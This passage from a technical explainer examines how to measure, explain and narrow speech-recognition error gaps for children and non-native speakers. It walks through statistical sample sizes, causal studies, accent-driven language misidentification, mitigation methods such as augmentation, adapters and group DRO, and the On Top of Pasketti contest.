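| 20 points | 251 | 63 | 28 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low, because the formula assumes that the auditor already knows the spread. A pilot with 10 or 15 people from each group gives a rough estimate of it. If the spread differs between groups, as it may between adults and young children, the auditor can replace twice the squared spread in the formula with the sum of the two groups' squared spreads.

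Very short recordings raise the number of speakers needed. With a true spread of 15 points between speakers and a WER of 30%, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 46 speakers per group if each says 30 words, 36 if each says 300, and 35 if each says 3,000.

Comparing more groups requires more speakers in each group. An auditor who compares ten first-language groups with native speakers might lower the false-alarm risk for each comparison from 5% to 0.5%, which keeps the risk of any false alarm across all ten to no more than 5%. Detecting a 10-point gap would then take about 60 speakers per group instead of 35.

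### What to do with small groups

Researchers often leave out groups that are too small to give reliable results. Veliche and colleagues, for example, excluded people over 65 and non-binary people from Fair-Speech's results. This avoids publishing a noisy figure, but it also hides any problem in those groups. Lum and colleagues object that the practice can further marginalize already marginalized people.

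A good overall result doesn't show that a system works well for a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates audit results for a system that fails in 15% of cases for 1% of users and in 2% of cases for everyone else, when the allowed failure rate is 5%. An audit of 400 randomly chosen cases would pass this system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 would almost always pass it. Larger random samples make a pass more likely because they measure the low overall failure rate more precisely.

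Reliably certifying a small group that does meet the limit would take a random sample of 31,200 cases, of which about 312 would come from that group. Recruiting those 312 directly would take far less work. Audits of speech recognition can likewise recruit more non-native children, for example, than their share of the population, then weight each group by its population share when calculating any overall WER.

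When researchers can't record more speakers, they often merge small groups into an "other" category. Herron and colleagues accept this in some cases, although it can hide differences between the groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, keep the groups separate and use data from related groups to improve each estimate. To estimate the WER for older non-native women, such a model would use data from that group and from other older speakers, other non-native speakers and other women. The estimate would depart from the pattern in the related groups only as far as the group's own data justify.

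Herlihy and colleagues found this model considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for groups with fewer than 25 observations. But it can hide a problem that affects only one small group. If a recognizer fails badly only on older non-native women, and the data include just four of them, the model will pull their estimate towards the better results of the other groups. An auditor should therefore publish the group's own WER, number of speakers and interval next to the model's estimate.

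## Finding what causes a gap

A gap between children and adults may come from the children's voices, their pronunciation, their wording, noise in the room, the recognizer's training data or several of these at once. The remedy depends on the cause. Adding more recordings of children to the training data helps if it has too few voices like theirs, but does little to reduce errors caused by a bad microphone.

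### Children's voices and speech

The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords to the lips, works roughly like a tube closed at one end. Its lowest resonance is:

frequency = speed of sound / (4 × length of the tract)

If sound travels at 350 metres per second, a man's 17.5-centimetre vocal tract has its lowest resonance at about 500 hertz (vibrations per second), and a young child's 12-centimetre tract has its lowest at about 730 hertz. Recognizers distinguish vowels largely by these resonances, so a child's vowel can have resonances similar to those of a different vowel spoken by an adult.

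High pitch makes the resonances harder to locate. A voiced sound has energy mainly at multiples of its pitch. A man speaking at 120 hertz has 25 of these multiples up to 3,000 hertz, while a child speaking at 300 hertz has only 10, spaced farther apart.

Shi and colleagues saw this mismatch in reverse. BabAR, a recognizer built for young children, returned nothing for 501 of 1,188 recordings of adults. When the team raised the pitch of 80 such recordings by seven semitones, or about 50%, BabAR produced output for all but 8% of them. The words and speakers were the same, so the sound of the voice alone was enough to make BabAR fail. However, pitch-shifting software can also move the voice's resonances, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two. It also shows only that BabAR produced output, not that the output was correct.

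Children's speech also varies more than adults' from one utterance to the next, because children are still learning to control their tongue, lips and breath. A recognizer therefore has to learn a wider range of sounds for each word. Feng and colleagues note that variability within a group often keeps error rates high even when a system is trained only on that group's speech.

Some of the variation follows patterns. Many young children say *poon* for *spoon*, or *tup* for *cup* because they make the *k* too far forward in the mouth. If such patterns caused most errors, a developer could list them and train the recognizer to handle them. In *Analysis of phone errors in computer recognition of children's speech*, Fringi, Lehman and Russell compare this explanation with another, that children's speech is simply more variable. In a related paper, *Evidence of Phonological Processes in Automatic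 Recognition of Children's Speech*, they compared the sounds a recognizer confused in the speech of children aged 5 to 9 with those it confused in adults' speech. It confused more sounds in the children's speech. Some of these confusions matched the known patterns, but the patterns accounted for only a relatively small part of the errors.

Phonetic categories designed for adult speech may also fit children's speech badly. For example, a toddler's consonant may lie between a *t* and a *k*, but the annotator has to choose one. On young children's speech, BabAR replaced 21.4% of the sounds with others and missed 15.8%, whereas current recognizers have a phoneme error rate (PER) below 10% on clearly recorded adult reading. Lavechin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to noisy home recordings and partly to the adult categories.

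Children's unfinished grammar causes errors at a later stage, in the language model. Even when a child says *him goed there* clearly, a language model trained on adult sentences assigns it a low probability and may change it to *he goes there*. Recordings of children reading aloud can't reveal this problem, because the text supplies the grammar.

### A causal analysis of children's errors

Age, pronunciation and the difficulty of the text tend to change together, so error rates by age can't show which of them matters. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, tried to separate their effects. They ran four models on 42,521 recordings from OGI Kids, in which 993 children from kindergarten to grade 10 read words and sentences. They then drew a diagram with arrows from each assumed cause to its effects. In this diagram, age affects errors both directly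 and through pronunciation.

The corpus included each child's age and gender and the number of words in each recording. The team used software to estimate noise, vocabulary difficulty and pronunciation. It used a statistical model to estimate how much each type of error would change, on average, if one factor moved from one value to another. The table gives these average causal effects for a small Whisper model without extra training. A minus sign means fewer errors as the factor increases.

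| Factor | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the recording | −5.10 | +1.02 | −3.45 |
| Age | −3.25 | −0.20 | −2.16 |
| Pronunciation score | −1.25 | −0.18 | +0.35 |
| Clarity of the recording | −1.21 | +0.14 | −0.21 |
| Gender | +0.62 | +0.37 | +1.15 |

The number of words and age had the largest effects in most comparisons across the four models. Singh and colleagues conclude that gender matters least, but this holds only for substitutions. In the table, gender had a larger effect on Whisper's insertions than pronunciation or noise did.

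The study included no adults, so these effects explain why recognizers do better on some children's recordings than on others. They are not percentage shares of the gap between children and adults. They are also hard to rank, because a step up in age and a step up in clarity are different kinds of change.

The effects of age and number of words, the two largest, are hard to separate in this corpus because children up to grade 5 read one set of texts, while those in grades 6 to 10 read mostly single words. Whisper's word error rate (WER) fell from 84.6% in kindergarten to 18.7% in grade 5, then rose to 30.3% in grade 6. The diagram has no arrow from age to the number of words, although grade largely determined what the children read. In kindergarten, more than half of Whisper's errors were insertions, which suggests that it often hallucinated on the youngest children's speech.

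The pronunciation score has a weakness too. It compares the probabilities that a speech model assigns to the expected sound and to the most likely sound. A child who pronounces a word correctly in an unusually high voice might therefore get a low score, and some of the effect of the child's voice would be wrongly attributed to pronunciation.

In a follow-up, *Causal Structure Discovery for Error Diagnostics of Children’s ASR*, Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025) used two algorithms to draw the diagram from the data. The algorithms test which factors remain related when the others are held constant. Both produced the same diagram, in which gender has no effect on errors and age directly affects only substitutions.

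In the hand-drawn diagram, noise affected Whisper's substitutions more than its insertions, but in the learned diagram, noise has an arrow only to insertions. The learned result makes sense if the recognizer transcribes other children talking in the background. Since both diagrams describe the same recordings, the study's conclusions about noise depend on which diagram is used.

The first study also reports that extra training on children's speech roughly halved the effect of age on wav2vec2's substitutions, from −4.36 to −2.12, but barely changed it for Whisper. Even this result is uncertain, because the study's tables are inconsistent about whether the training helped. One shows wav2vec2's WER on OGI Kids falling from 54.0% to 32.4%, while another shows it rising in every grade.

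### What non-native speakers carry over

People who learn a language later in life often replace its unfamiliar sounds with the nearest ones from their first language, which linguists call transfer. For instance, Spanish has one vowel where English has the two that distinguish *ship* from *sheep*, so a Spanish speaker may pronounce both words alike, making them hard for the recognizer to distinguish by sound.

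Some of the non-native gap arises at the level of sounds. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* tested two models that output phonetic symbols instead of words. In one speech dataset, error rates were higher for speakers from Asia and Latin America than for native speakers from six regions of the United States.

In their Dutch audits, Feng and colleagues looked for the sounds responsible for the gaps. They used a dictionary to convert the transcripts into sounds, then calculated an error rate for each sound. In the 2023 hybrid system's results, native and non-native speakers shared only two of the five sounds with the highest error rates. The non-native speakers' worst two were the vowels in *huis* ("house") and *nu* ("now"), both notoriously hard for learners. Native children and teenagers, by contrast, shared four of their five worst sounds. In the 2021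 audit, they noticed that the recognizer had trouble with children's *s*-like sounds, mixing up *s* and *z* in words such as *zullen* ("will").

Feng and colleagues conclude from the overlap in the groups' worst-recognized sounds that pronunciation explains only a fraction of the gaps, but their method can't really establish that. Suppose a recognizer misses every sound twice as often for children as for teenagers because children pronounce everything less precisely. Both groups would then have the same five worst sounds, even though pronunciation caused the whole gap. Comparing how much each sound's error rate rises between groups would be a better test than comparing rankings.

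Results by proficiency give some further support for pronunciation as a cause. With the 2023 systems, WER generally fell as learners' proficiency rose, although it had not in the 2021 audit. Both tests used the same 45 adults, so the sample is still small.

Hesitation and word choice can also cause errors. When a learner says *I have, eh, I am here since, since two years*, the recognizer may transcribe the restarts as extra words, and its language model assigns a low probability to the sentence. If hesitation and word choice were the main cause of the non-native gap, the gap should be wider in free speech than in reading. With the 2023 hybrid, it was about nine points narrower in free speech, which suggests that sound is the main cause for that system. With Whisper, it was slightly wider, so wording may matter more there.

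### Accents mistaken for other languages

A strong accent can make software misidentify the language someone is speaking. Kim and colleagues tested this with a language identifier from Meta that chooses among 4,017 languages. It recognized only 14% of the clips in Svarah as English, compared with 57% in L2-ARCTIC and 93% in ALLSSTAR. It often labelled Hindi speakers' English as Punjabi or Telugu, Spanish speakers' as Catalan, and Cantonese speakers' as Mandarin.

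The team traced the mistakes to the identifier's internal representation of speech, which treats each recording as a point in a many-dimensional space. Using only native speech, they found the direction that best separates English from the speakers' first languages. Accented English lay between the two. Removing this direction raised the share of Svarah clips identified as English by 51 to 71 percentage points across five versions of the identifier, and the share of L2-ARCTIC clips by 17 to 24 points. Removing random directions had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed the suspected cause and the errors largely disappeared.

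The Svarah speakers are Indian but not necessarily learners of English, so the 14% shows how the identifier handles Indian accents but is weak evidence of how it handles learners.

Multilingual speech recognizers such as Whisper guess the language when the user doesn't specify it, and a wrong guess can make the whole transcript useless. An auditor should state whether the language was set in advance, and ideally test both ways. If most of a gap disappears when the language is set, the recognizer can handle the accent but misidentifies the language.

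### Thin training data

A lack of training data is the most common explanation for gaps, and a plausible one for children and learners. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on JASMIN. The relative drop in WER was about two thirds for older native speakers and for non-native adults, 72% for children with another first language, and 81% for native children.

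The extra recordings trained Whisper on JASMIN's microphones, tasks and transcription style as well as these groups' voices, which may be one reason recognition improved so much for every group. A fairer test would add the same amount of JASMIN speech from a different group and compare the improvements.

A group's share of the training data can also be a poor guide to its error rate. The Dutch systems in the 2023 audit were trained on 230 hours of men's speech and 193 hours of women's, yet they recognized women as well as or better than men in most comparisons. But Feng and colleagues found that rare sounds, which also appear less often in the training data, tended to have more errors. Counting the hours of speech from each group would not reveal a shortage of particular sounds.

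The effect of a group's share of the training data is hard to isolate because companies often don't publish what data they trained their models on, and recordings of underrepresented groups may also be noisier or have worse transcripts. A clean experiment would be to train the same model several times on the same total number of hours, changing only the proportion of children's speech. This is expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

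The reverse experiment, which keeps the data fixed and changes the model, is easier. Feng and colleagues trained their hybrid and encoder-decoder systems on the same recordings. On read speech, the non-native gap was 23.1 points for the hybrid and 24.5 for the encoder-decoder. When people talked to a machine, the gaps were 13.9 and 16.7 points. The system's design made some difference, but that difference was much smaller than the gap itself.

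### Nine recognizers with three kinds of decoder

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether a stronger language model makes speech recognition less fair. They compared nine speech recognition models on about 43,000 recordings from Common Voice and Fair-Speech, grouping speakers by ethnicity, accent, gender, age and first language. One had no language model, three Whisper models had a built-in one, and five fed the audio into a large language model (LLM). The table gives WER by ethnicity on Fair-Speech.

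| Model | Language model | Black speakers | White speakers | Black / White | Highest / lowest of seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 large | None | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | Built-in | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper medium | Built-in | 12.4% | 9.8% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Built-in | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | LLM | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
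| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | LLM | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | LLM | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | LLM | 13.4% | 10.0% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | LLM | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The team concludes that LLM decoders do not widen ethnic gaps, because the ratio of WERs between the worst- and best-served groups was 2.3 to 3.7 for these models and 3.1 to 4.0 for Whisper. This conclusion depends on which groups are compared. Whisper had its lowest WER for Asian speakers and a fairly high WER for White speakers, so its ratio between Black and White speakers was 1.1 to 1.8, compared with 1.3 to 3.7 for the LLM decoders.

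Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers of all nine models, but their WER was three times that of White speakers. Black speakers would still be better off with it than with wav2vec2, whose ratio is only 1.6, because their WER is 33.1 points lower with the Qwen model. White speakers' WER is 23.5 points lower. The Qwen model's ratio is higher only because White speakers' WER fell by a larger proportion, 89% compared with 80%. We can't tell from this comparison whether the decoder was responsible for these differences because the models also differ in their training data, as Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge.

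On Indian-accented speech, Whisper large-v3 had a higher total error rate than the small and medium models because it inserted more words that the speakers didn't say. It inserted 9.62 words for every 100 spoken, compared with 3.22 for the small model and 1.53 for the medium model. It was otherwise the best of the three at recognizing what the speakers said, with substitutions and deletions together at 9.4%, compared with 14.4% for the small model and 11.7% for the medium model.

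One or a few runaway transcripts may have caused most of the jump. Like the results on Svarah, this result is also weak evidence about language learners, because Indian-accented speakers are not necessarily non-native.

To see what triggers such failures, the team damaged the recordings by adding noise, echo or silence, or by deleting stretches of sound. Adding long silences cut the number of words Whisper large-v3 inserted from 9.6 to 2.6 per 100 for Indian accents, but raised it from 0.8 to 22.1 for accents from England, so hallucination doesn't depend on accent alone. Moderate noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but slightly lowered it for Canadian ones, so an audit on clean recordings could understate the gap in everyday use.

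When the team deleted 30% of the sound, the ratio between ethnic groups shrank for every model, but only because everyone's transcripts became bad.

Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the encoder matters more than the size of the language model. Some encoders compress the audio heavily, which may discard details that distinguish accents. Among three LLM-based models of similar size, the ratio between accents rose with compression, from 1.8 to 2.0 to 3.3. But the models come from three companies and differ in many other ways. For ethnicity, the model that compressed the most had the smallest ratio.

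The differences between first languages are even harder to interpret. The highest ratio, 15.05, came from Whisper small, which had a WER of 14.3% for native French speakers and 1.0% for native Filipino speakers. Its WER for native Tagalog speakers was 3.3%, more than three times the Filipino figure, even though Filipino is a standardized form of Tagalog. This suggests that much of the variation is noise. According to the paper's text, ratios for the LLM decoders were no higher than 5.38, but its table lists 6.74 for the smaller Qwen model and 10.48 for the smaller Granite model.

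### Tests that separate causes

An auditor can narrow down the causes of a gap by changing one thing at a time. If everyone says the same words, any remaining gap must come from the sound or the recording. This only works if the words really are the same. On Fair-Speech, all five LLM-based models made at least 1.5 times as many errors on men as on women, while on Common Voice the difference was small. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Fair-Speech's controlled prompts, which they think expose differences in sound. But Fair-Speech's speakers worded their own commands, so the gap may instead come from men and women saying different things.

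For spontaneous speech, adults can re-record the children's exact sentences, including the mistakes. Suppose WER is 10% for adults' own sentences, 16% for adults repeating the children's sentences and 35% for the children themselves. About 6 points of the 25-point gap come from wording, and the other 19 from voice, pronunciation and recording conditions. The split is approximate because an adult repeating a hesitation doesn't sound like a child searching for a word.

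To test whether pitch contributes to a gap, an auditor can lower the pitch of children's recordings, which keeps the words, timing and most of the pronunciation the same, and see whether errors fall. The processing itself can cause errors, so the auditor should also shift some adult recordings by a similar amount and back again as a control. The same equipment can also affect voices differently. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degrade women's voices more than men's.

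Voice conversion, which makes one speaker sound like another, is an imperfect way to test how a speaker's group affects recognition, because speech carries the words and the speaker's identity, accent and emotion in the same signal, and software can't cleanly change one and leave the rest alone. A converter trained on classroom recordings of children may add classroom noise. It may also smooth an unusual pronunciation into a standard one, removing part of what makes real children's speech hard to recognize. And if the original speaker is an adult, it usually leaves the adult's vocabulary and grammar in place.

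Converting adult voices into other adult voices helps to measure how many errors the conversion itself causes. Suppose a recognizer's WER is 5% on the original adult recordings, 9% after conversion to other adult voices and 17% after conversion to children's voices. The conversion itself probably accounts for about 4 of the 12 extra points, leaving 8 for the childlike voice. Some of those 8 points may come from artifacts that appear only when the software makes a voice much higher. To check for this, a few people should transcribe both sets of converted recordings. If they also mishear the childlike versions more often, the conversion may have damaged the words.

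## Narrowing a gap and checking that it narrowed

Developers can try to narrow a gap by changing the training recordings, the sound that reaches the network, the training method, or what the model receives when someone uses it. Lin and colleagues sort remedies into similar stages. Most remedies reduce errors for several groups at once, so the gap narrows only if the worse-served group improves more. In the Dutch augmentation test, for instance, the average error fell while most bias measures rose.

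### Altered copies of existing recordings

Augmentation can alter recordings in several ways. Playing each recording at 90% and 110% of its original speed exposes the network to more tempos. Shifting the pitch makes one speaker sound like several. Masking, best known as SpecAugment, blanks out random moments and frequency bands so that the network can't depend on any single cue. Voice conversion adds new voices saying the same words.

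Zhang, Herygers and colleagues tried all four on Flemish in *Exploring Data Augmentation in Bias Mitigation Against Non-Native-Accented Speech* (2023). They trained a baseline system on about 690 hours of native adults' speech from CGN. They then added 11.4 hours of native and 8.8 hours of non-native speech from JASMIN, and finally added altered copies of both. The table gives WER on read speech from 18 native and 12 non-native speakers.

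| Training data | Native | Non-native | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGN only | 30.2% | 51.8% | 21.6 points | 1.7 |
| CGN with masking | 22.0% | 46.2% | 24.2 points | 2.1 |
| CGN and native JASMIN | 7.2% | 25.4% | 18.2 points | 3.5 |
| CGN and non-native JASMIN | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.5 points | 1.3 |
| CGN and both | 6.1% | 11.0% | 4.9 points | 1.8 |
| CGN, both and altered copies | 3.9% | 7.5% | 3.6 points | 1.9 |
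| The same with masking | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.9 points | 1.8 |

Masking alone helped native speakers more than non-native speakers, so the gap grew. Real speech made by far the biggest difference. Fewer than nine hours of non-native recordings cut that group's WER from 51.8% to 12.5%. Altered copies of the non-native recordings helped about equally, with changes to speed, pitch or voice each lowering non-native WER from 11.0% to 9.3% or 9.4%.

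These gains may be larger than new speakers would see in everyday use. JASMIN's speakers read from shared sets of passages, so many of the test sentences probably also appeared in the training data. Adding both sets of JASMIN recordings cut native speakers' WER by 80% on read speech, but by only 46% when they talked to a machine.

The system with the smallest gap in the table, 2.5 points, made far more errors for both groups than the last system, whose gap is 2.9 points. The difference between those two gaps could easily be chance, because there were only 12 non-native speakers. From the first row to the last, the gap shrank by 87% while the ratio rose slightly.

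Zhang and colleagues also ignore the direction of a gap, because their formula takes its absolute value. When people talked to a machine, the system in the last row had a WER of 18.7% for native speakers and 17.0% for non-native speakers. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a slight increase in bias against non-native accents, although the error rate was higher for native speakers. Keeping the minus sign would show which group had the higher error rate.

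Text-to-speech software can produce recordings of words that are missing from the training data. Flasterstein and colleagues describe a contest entry in which Mitchell DeHaven used such software to generate single words, including diagnostic terms that speech-language pathologists use. The entry won a prize, but Flasterstein and colleagues give no score for the same model without the synthetic speech, so the effect of that speech is unclear.

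### New recordings and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of recordings. Its apparent benefit depends on how closely the test resembles those recordings. When The Learning Agency fine-tuned Whisper on two collections of children's speech, errors fell by 12% to 30% on parts of the same collections held back from training.

Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test: they fine-tuned several models on the 283 hours of CHILDES clips they had prepared for training, then tested them on four other collections of children's speech. The best average reduction in WER was 19.5%. This gain came entirely from repairing an existing archive, which can be an alternative to recording more children.

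Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at speech unlike the recordings used to tune it. *Automatic Screening for Children with Speech Disorder using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) reports results for a small Whisper model on two collections of children's speech. After fine-tuning, its WER fell from 16.3% to 7.0% on ENNI, in which children tell stories, but rose from 17.6% to 29.5% on MyST, in which they talk about science. Testing only on ENNI would have missed the increase, though differences in transcription style may account for part of it. Mixing recordings from other groups and tasks into the fine-tuning data usually limits this kind of loss.

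### Correcting for vocal tract length

Vocal tract length normalization (VTLN) compensates for children's shorter vocal tracts by rescaling the frequencies in each speaker's recordings:

normalized frequency = *a* × original frequency

The ideal *a* is roughly the speaker's vocal tract length divided by a reference length. For a child with a 12-centimetre tract and a reference of 17.5 centimetres, *a* is about 0.69, which moves the child's lowest resonance from 730 hertz to 500. Since the software has no measurement of the speaker's vocal tract, it typically tries several values of *a* and keeps the one that makes the recording most probable under its model of speech.

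Patel and Scharenborg (2023), in *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias*, combined VTLN with speed changes and masking for Dutch. They report that average WER across the speaker groups fell by about 7% and bias by about 4%, but these figures don't isolate the effect of VTLN. VTLN can't correct a child's pronunciation or grammar, and it should do little for non-native adults, whose vocal tracts are no different from those of native adults.

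### Small add-on modules for each age group

An adapter is a small network inserted between the layers of a large one. During training, only the adapter changes, so the developer can remove it later and get the original model back. Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, added one after each of the 24 encoder layers of a Parakeet model. Each adapter computes:

output = *h* + *U* · φ(*D* · norm(*h*))

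Here *h* is the layer's output, a list of 1,024 numbers for each moment of speech, and norm puts those numbers on a common scale. *D* compresses them to 128, φ is a simple nonlinear function, and *U* expands the result back to 1,024. The adapters have 6.3 million adjustable numbers, compared with 600 million in the whole model.

A single set of adapters trained on all the children cut overall WER from 23.8% to 12.5%. The WER gap between children aged 3 to 4 and those aged 8 to 11 fell from 43.5 percentage points to about 29, but the ratio of their error rates rose from 4.0 to about 4.4.

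Li then trained an extra adapter for each age group. Overall WER fell to 12.3%, and the average of the four age groups' WERs fell from 16.4% to 16.1%. Both improvements were statistically significant in a test that kept each child's recordings together, but they were small, and the test set had only 13 children aged 3 to 4. In a control, an extra adapter trained without age information raised WER to 13.1%, which suggests that the age information was responsible for the improvements.

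Software often has to estimate a child's age. Li's age classifier put 74.3% of recordings in the right age group and most of the rest in a neighbouring one. Combining the two most likely adapters kept overall WER at 12.3%, but WER for children aged 12 and over rose from 4.8% with the shared adapter to 5.2%. That group had only 17 children, so the rise may be due to chance.

### Hiding the accent

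Adversarial training takes the opposite approach and tries to remove information about the speaker's group. A second network, the classifier, learns to identify the accent from the encoder's output. The encoder learns to help the recognizer and hinder the classifier, by minimizing:

recognition loss − *k* × classification loss

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and *k* sets how strongly the encoder is trained to remove accent information. If the method works, the same word spoken in two accents produces similar encoder output. The classifier needs only accent labels, so developers can use accented recordings that nobody has transcribed. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used this method for Mandarin in *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition* and cut character errors by up to about 7%.

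The Acoustical Society of America's *Can You Hear Me Now?* describes a version of Whisper fine-tuned in this way for children's speech.

The drawback is that accent can help with recognition. A system that has detected a Spanish accent can treat *ship* as a possible match when the audio sounds like *sheep*. Lin and colleagues warn that simple attempts to remove a speaker's characteristics often damage the rest of the signal.

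### Weighting the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all recordings, so a group with few recordings has little influence. A worst-group objective minimizes the highest group loss instead. A common version, group DRO, gives every group a weight. After each training step, the software multiplies each group's weight by *e* raised to a small constant times the group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose adults have a loss of 0.5, children have a loss of 2.0, and both weights start at 0.5. With a constant of 0.1, the next weights are 0.46 for adults and 0.54 for children, and the children's weight keeps growing as long as their loss stays higher.

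In speech recognition, the loss can rise with the length of a recording even when recognition is no worse, so a group could get extra weight just because its recordings are longer. Faulty transcripts can have the same effect. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) grouped recordings of similar length and slowed the growth of the weights. Compared with their baselines, this reduced the error rate for the language with the highest error rate in a set by up to 47%. The result shows that the method can work for speech, but they compared languages rather than ages or accents, so it doesn't show how much children would gain.

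### Examples at the time of use

Some speech language models can adapt to a speaker without further training if the prompt includes a few recordings with their correct transcripts. In *TICL+* (2025), Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson choose those examples automatically. A recognizer makes a rough transcript of the new recording, and software finds stored recordings with similar text and ranks them by how much they sound like the new one. The model then receives the best matches along with the new recording. On four collections of children's speech, the method cut WER by up to about half compared with using no examples.

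An auditor should check where the examples come from. If children in the collection read the same sentences, a stored transcript may contain the exact answer, and the test will overstate how well the method works on conversation.

### The On Top of Pasketti project

DrivenData's project combined several of these remedies. With support from the Gates Foundation, it began in October 2024 by reviewing existing recordings and testing current models. Wetstone (2026) summarises that review and testing in *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids*. Transcribers then annotated 253 hours of children's speech, including 164 hours with phonetic labels.

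The open contest ran from January to April 2026 and drew 828 participants, who made more than 2,100 submissions for $120,000 in prizes. Flasterstein and colleagues report more than 515 hours of contest data. The three winners of the word track all fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and had WERs of 19.4% to 19.8%. These were less than half the WERs of Whisper and KidWhisper, a Whisper model fine-tuned on children's speech. Computing for the best entries cost an estimated $50 to $250, so the main obstacle for a small team is the shortage of labelled recordings.

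The winners' scores don't isolate the effect of augmentation. Flasterstein and colleagues credit it with the winners' final advantage, but one winner of a separate prize for noisy classrooms used none.

An average can also hide where fine-tuning failed. Kotaro Watanabe, the contest's overall winner, tried adapters on a Parakeet model before switching to Qwen. WER fell from 32.0% to 23.5% on the public test but only from 56.8% to 56.1% on noisy recordings. His best Qwen combination still had a WER of 48.4% on the noisy ones, so a teacher would have had a poor transcript of almost any busy lesson.

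Contestants' own tests could greatly understate their systems' error rates. ZFTurbo's *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* lists a WER of 10.1% for one entry on the data its developer had set aside, and 20.4% on the contest's hidden test. The hidden test may have contained different children, tasks or recording conditions.

After the contest, DrivenData retrained the winning approaches and released two models. It trained one of them, Pasketti-word, on 372 hours of children's speech. The model's WER is 31% for ages 3 to 4 but 10% to 11% for ages 5 to 11, so it is much better suited to a primary school than to a preschool.

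Pasketti-phonetic was trained on 116 hours of phonetically transcribed speech from about 1,700 children, supplemented by word transcripts. Its phoneme error rate is 36% at ages 3 to 4 and 16% from age 12 up, compared with 66% and 42% for PhoneticXeus, a leading open model. The gap between the youngest and oldest children is smaller for Pasketti-phonetic in percentage points (20 versus 24) but larger as a ratio: the youngest children's error rate is 2.3 times that of the oldest, versus 1.6 times for PhoneticXeus.

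The models' documentation, known as model cards, breaks down results by race, speech pathology, sex, setting and source collection. The source matters when interpreting the other figures because the contest's recordings vary widely. According to Li, they include reading, classroom conversations, children talking to robots, storytelling and clinical speech. If most children with a speech disorder come from clinical collections of single words, their WER reflects that task as well as their speech. The fairest comparison is between children with and without a disorder in the same collection. The same applies to race if some groups were recorded mainly in noisy classrooms.

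### Choosing between two remedies

Suppose a voice assistant has a WER of 6% for adults and 30% for children, and its developer can afford one of two remedies.

| | Adults | Children | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6% | 30% | 24 points | 5.0 |
| Remedy A | 5% | 27% | 22 points | 5.4 |
| Remedy B | 8% | 25% | 17 points | 3.1 |

Remedy A reduces errors for both children and adults, and it narrows the absolute gap between them but widens the relative one. Remedy B helps children more and narrows both gaps, but it increases adults' errors by a third.

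One way to choose between A and B is to count all errors. If *p* is the share of words that children say, errors per 100 words are 5 + 22*p* with A and 8 + 17*p* with B, so B produces fewer errors only if children say more than 60% of the words. By this measure, A is better for most households and B is better for a reading app.

An error may also do more harm to a child than to an adult, who can notice and correct it. If children say half the words, B is better once a child's error counts more than 1.5 times as much as an adult's. That threshold rises to 13.5 times if children say a tenth of the words.

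People disagree about whether it is acceptable for adults to lose any accuracy. Zhang and colleagues define reducing bias as narrowing the gap while maintaining performance for native speakers. Applying the same rule to adults would exclude B. But a worst-group objective would choose B, because its error rate for the worst-served group is 25% rather than 27%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection to levelling down applies fully to a remedy that leaves adults at 8% and children at 30%, because adults lose and nobody gains. It is weaker against B, because children gain. Supporters of B can add that adults got their 6% partly because developers collected so much adult speech, and that even at 8% their error rate would be less than a third of the children's. Opponents can reply that the adults who lose did not choose whose speech was collected, and that many of them depend on the software too.

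The opponents' case is strongest if the loss falls unevenly among adults. An average increase of 2 points in adults' error rate could mean no change for most and 10 points for the fifth who are older or have a strong accent. Remedy B would then move errors from one badly served group to another. The developer can check for this before release by breaking down the adults' results by age and accent.

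Developers can often use both remedies. If the software can tell adults from children, it can use remedy A for adults and remedy B for children, giving WERs of 5% and 25%. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the expected rates are 5.3% and 25.2%, provided the misclassified speakers are typical of their groups. They may not be, since a classifier is more likely to mistake an adult with a high voice for a child. Running two models also takes more computing resources, but adapters keep the increase small because both versions share the same underlying model.

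### Checking the result and its side effects

The old and new versions should transcribe the same recordings, because the change in WER usually varies less from person to person than WER itself. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in children's WER from 30% to 27%, about 22 children are enough if their individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing each version on different children would take about 390 children per version if their WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points.

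Showing that the gap itself narrowed is harder. Remedy A narrows the gap by only 2 points. If adults' changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting that narrowing takes about 57 people in each group.

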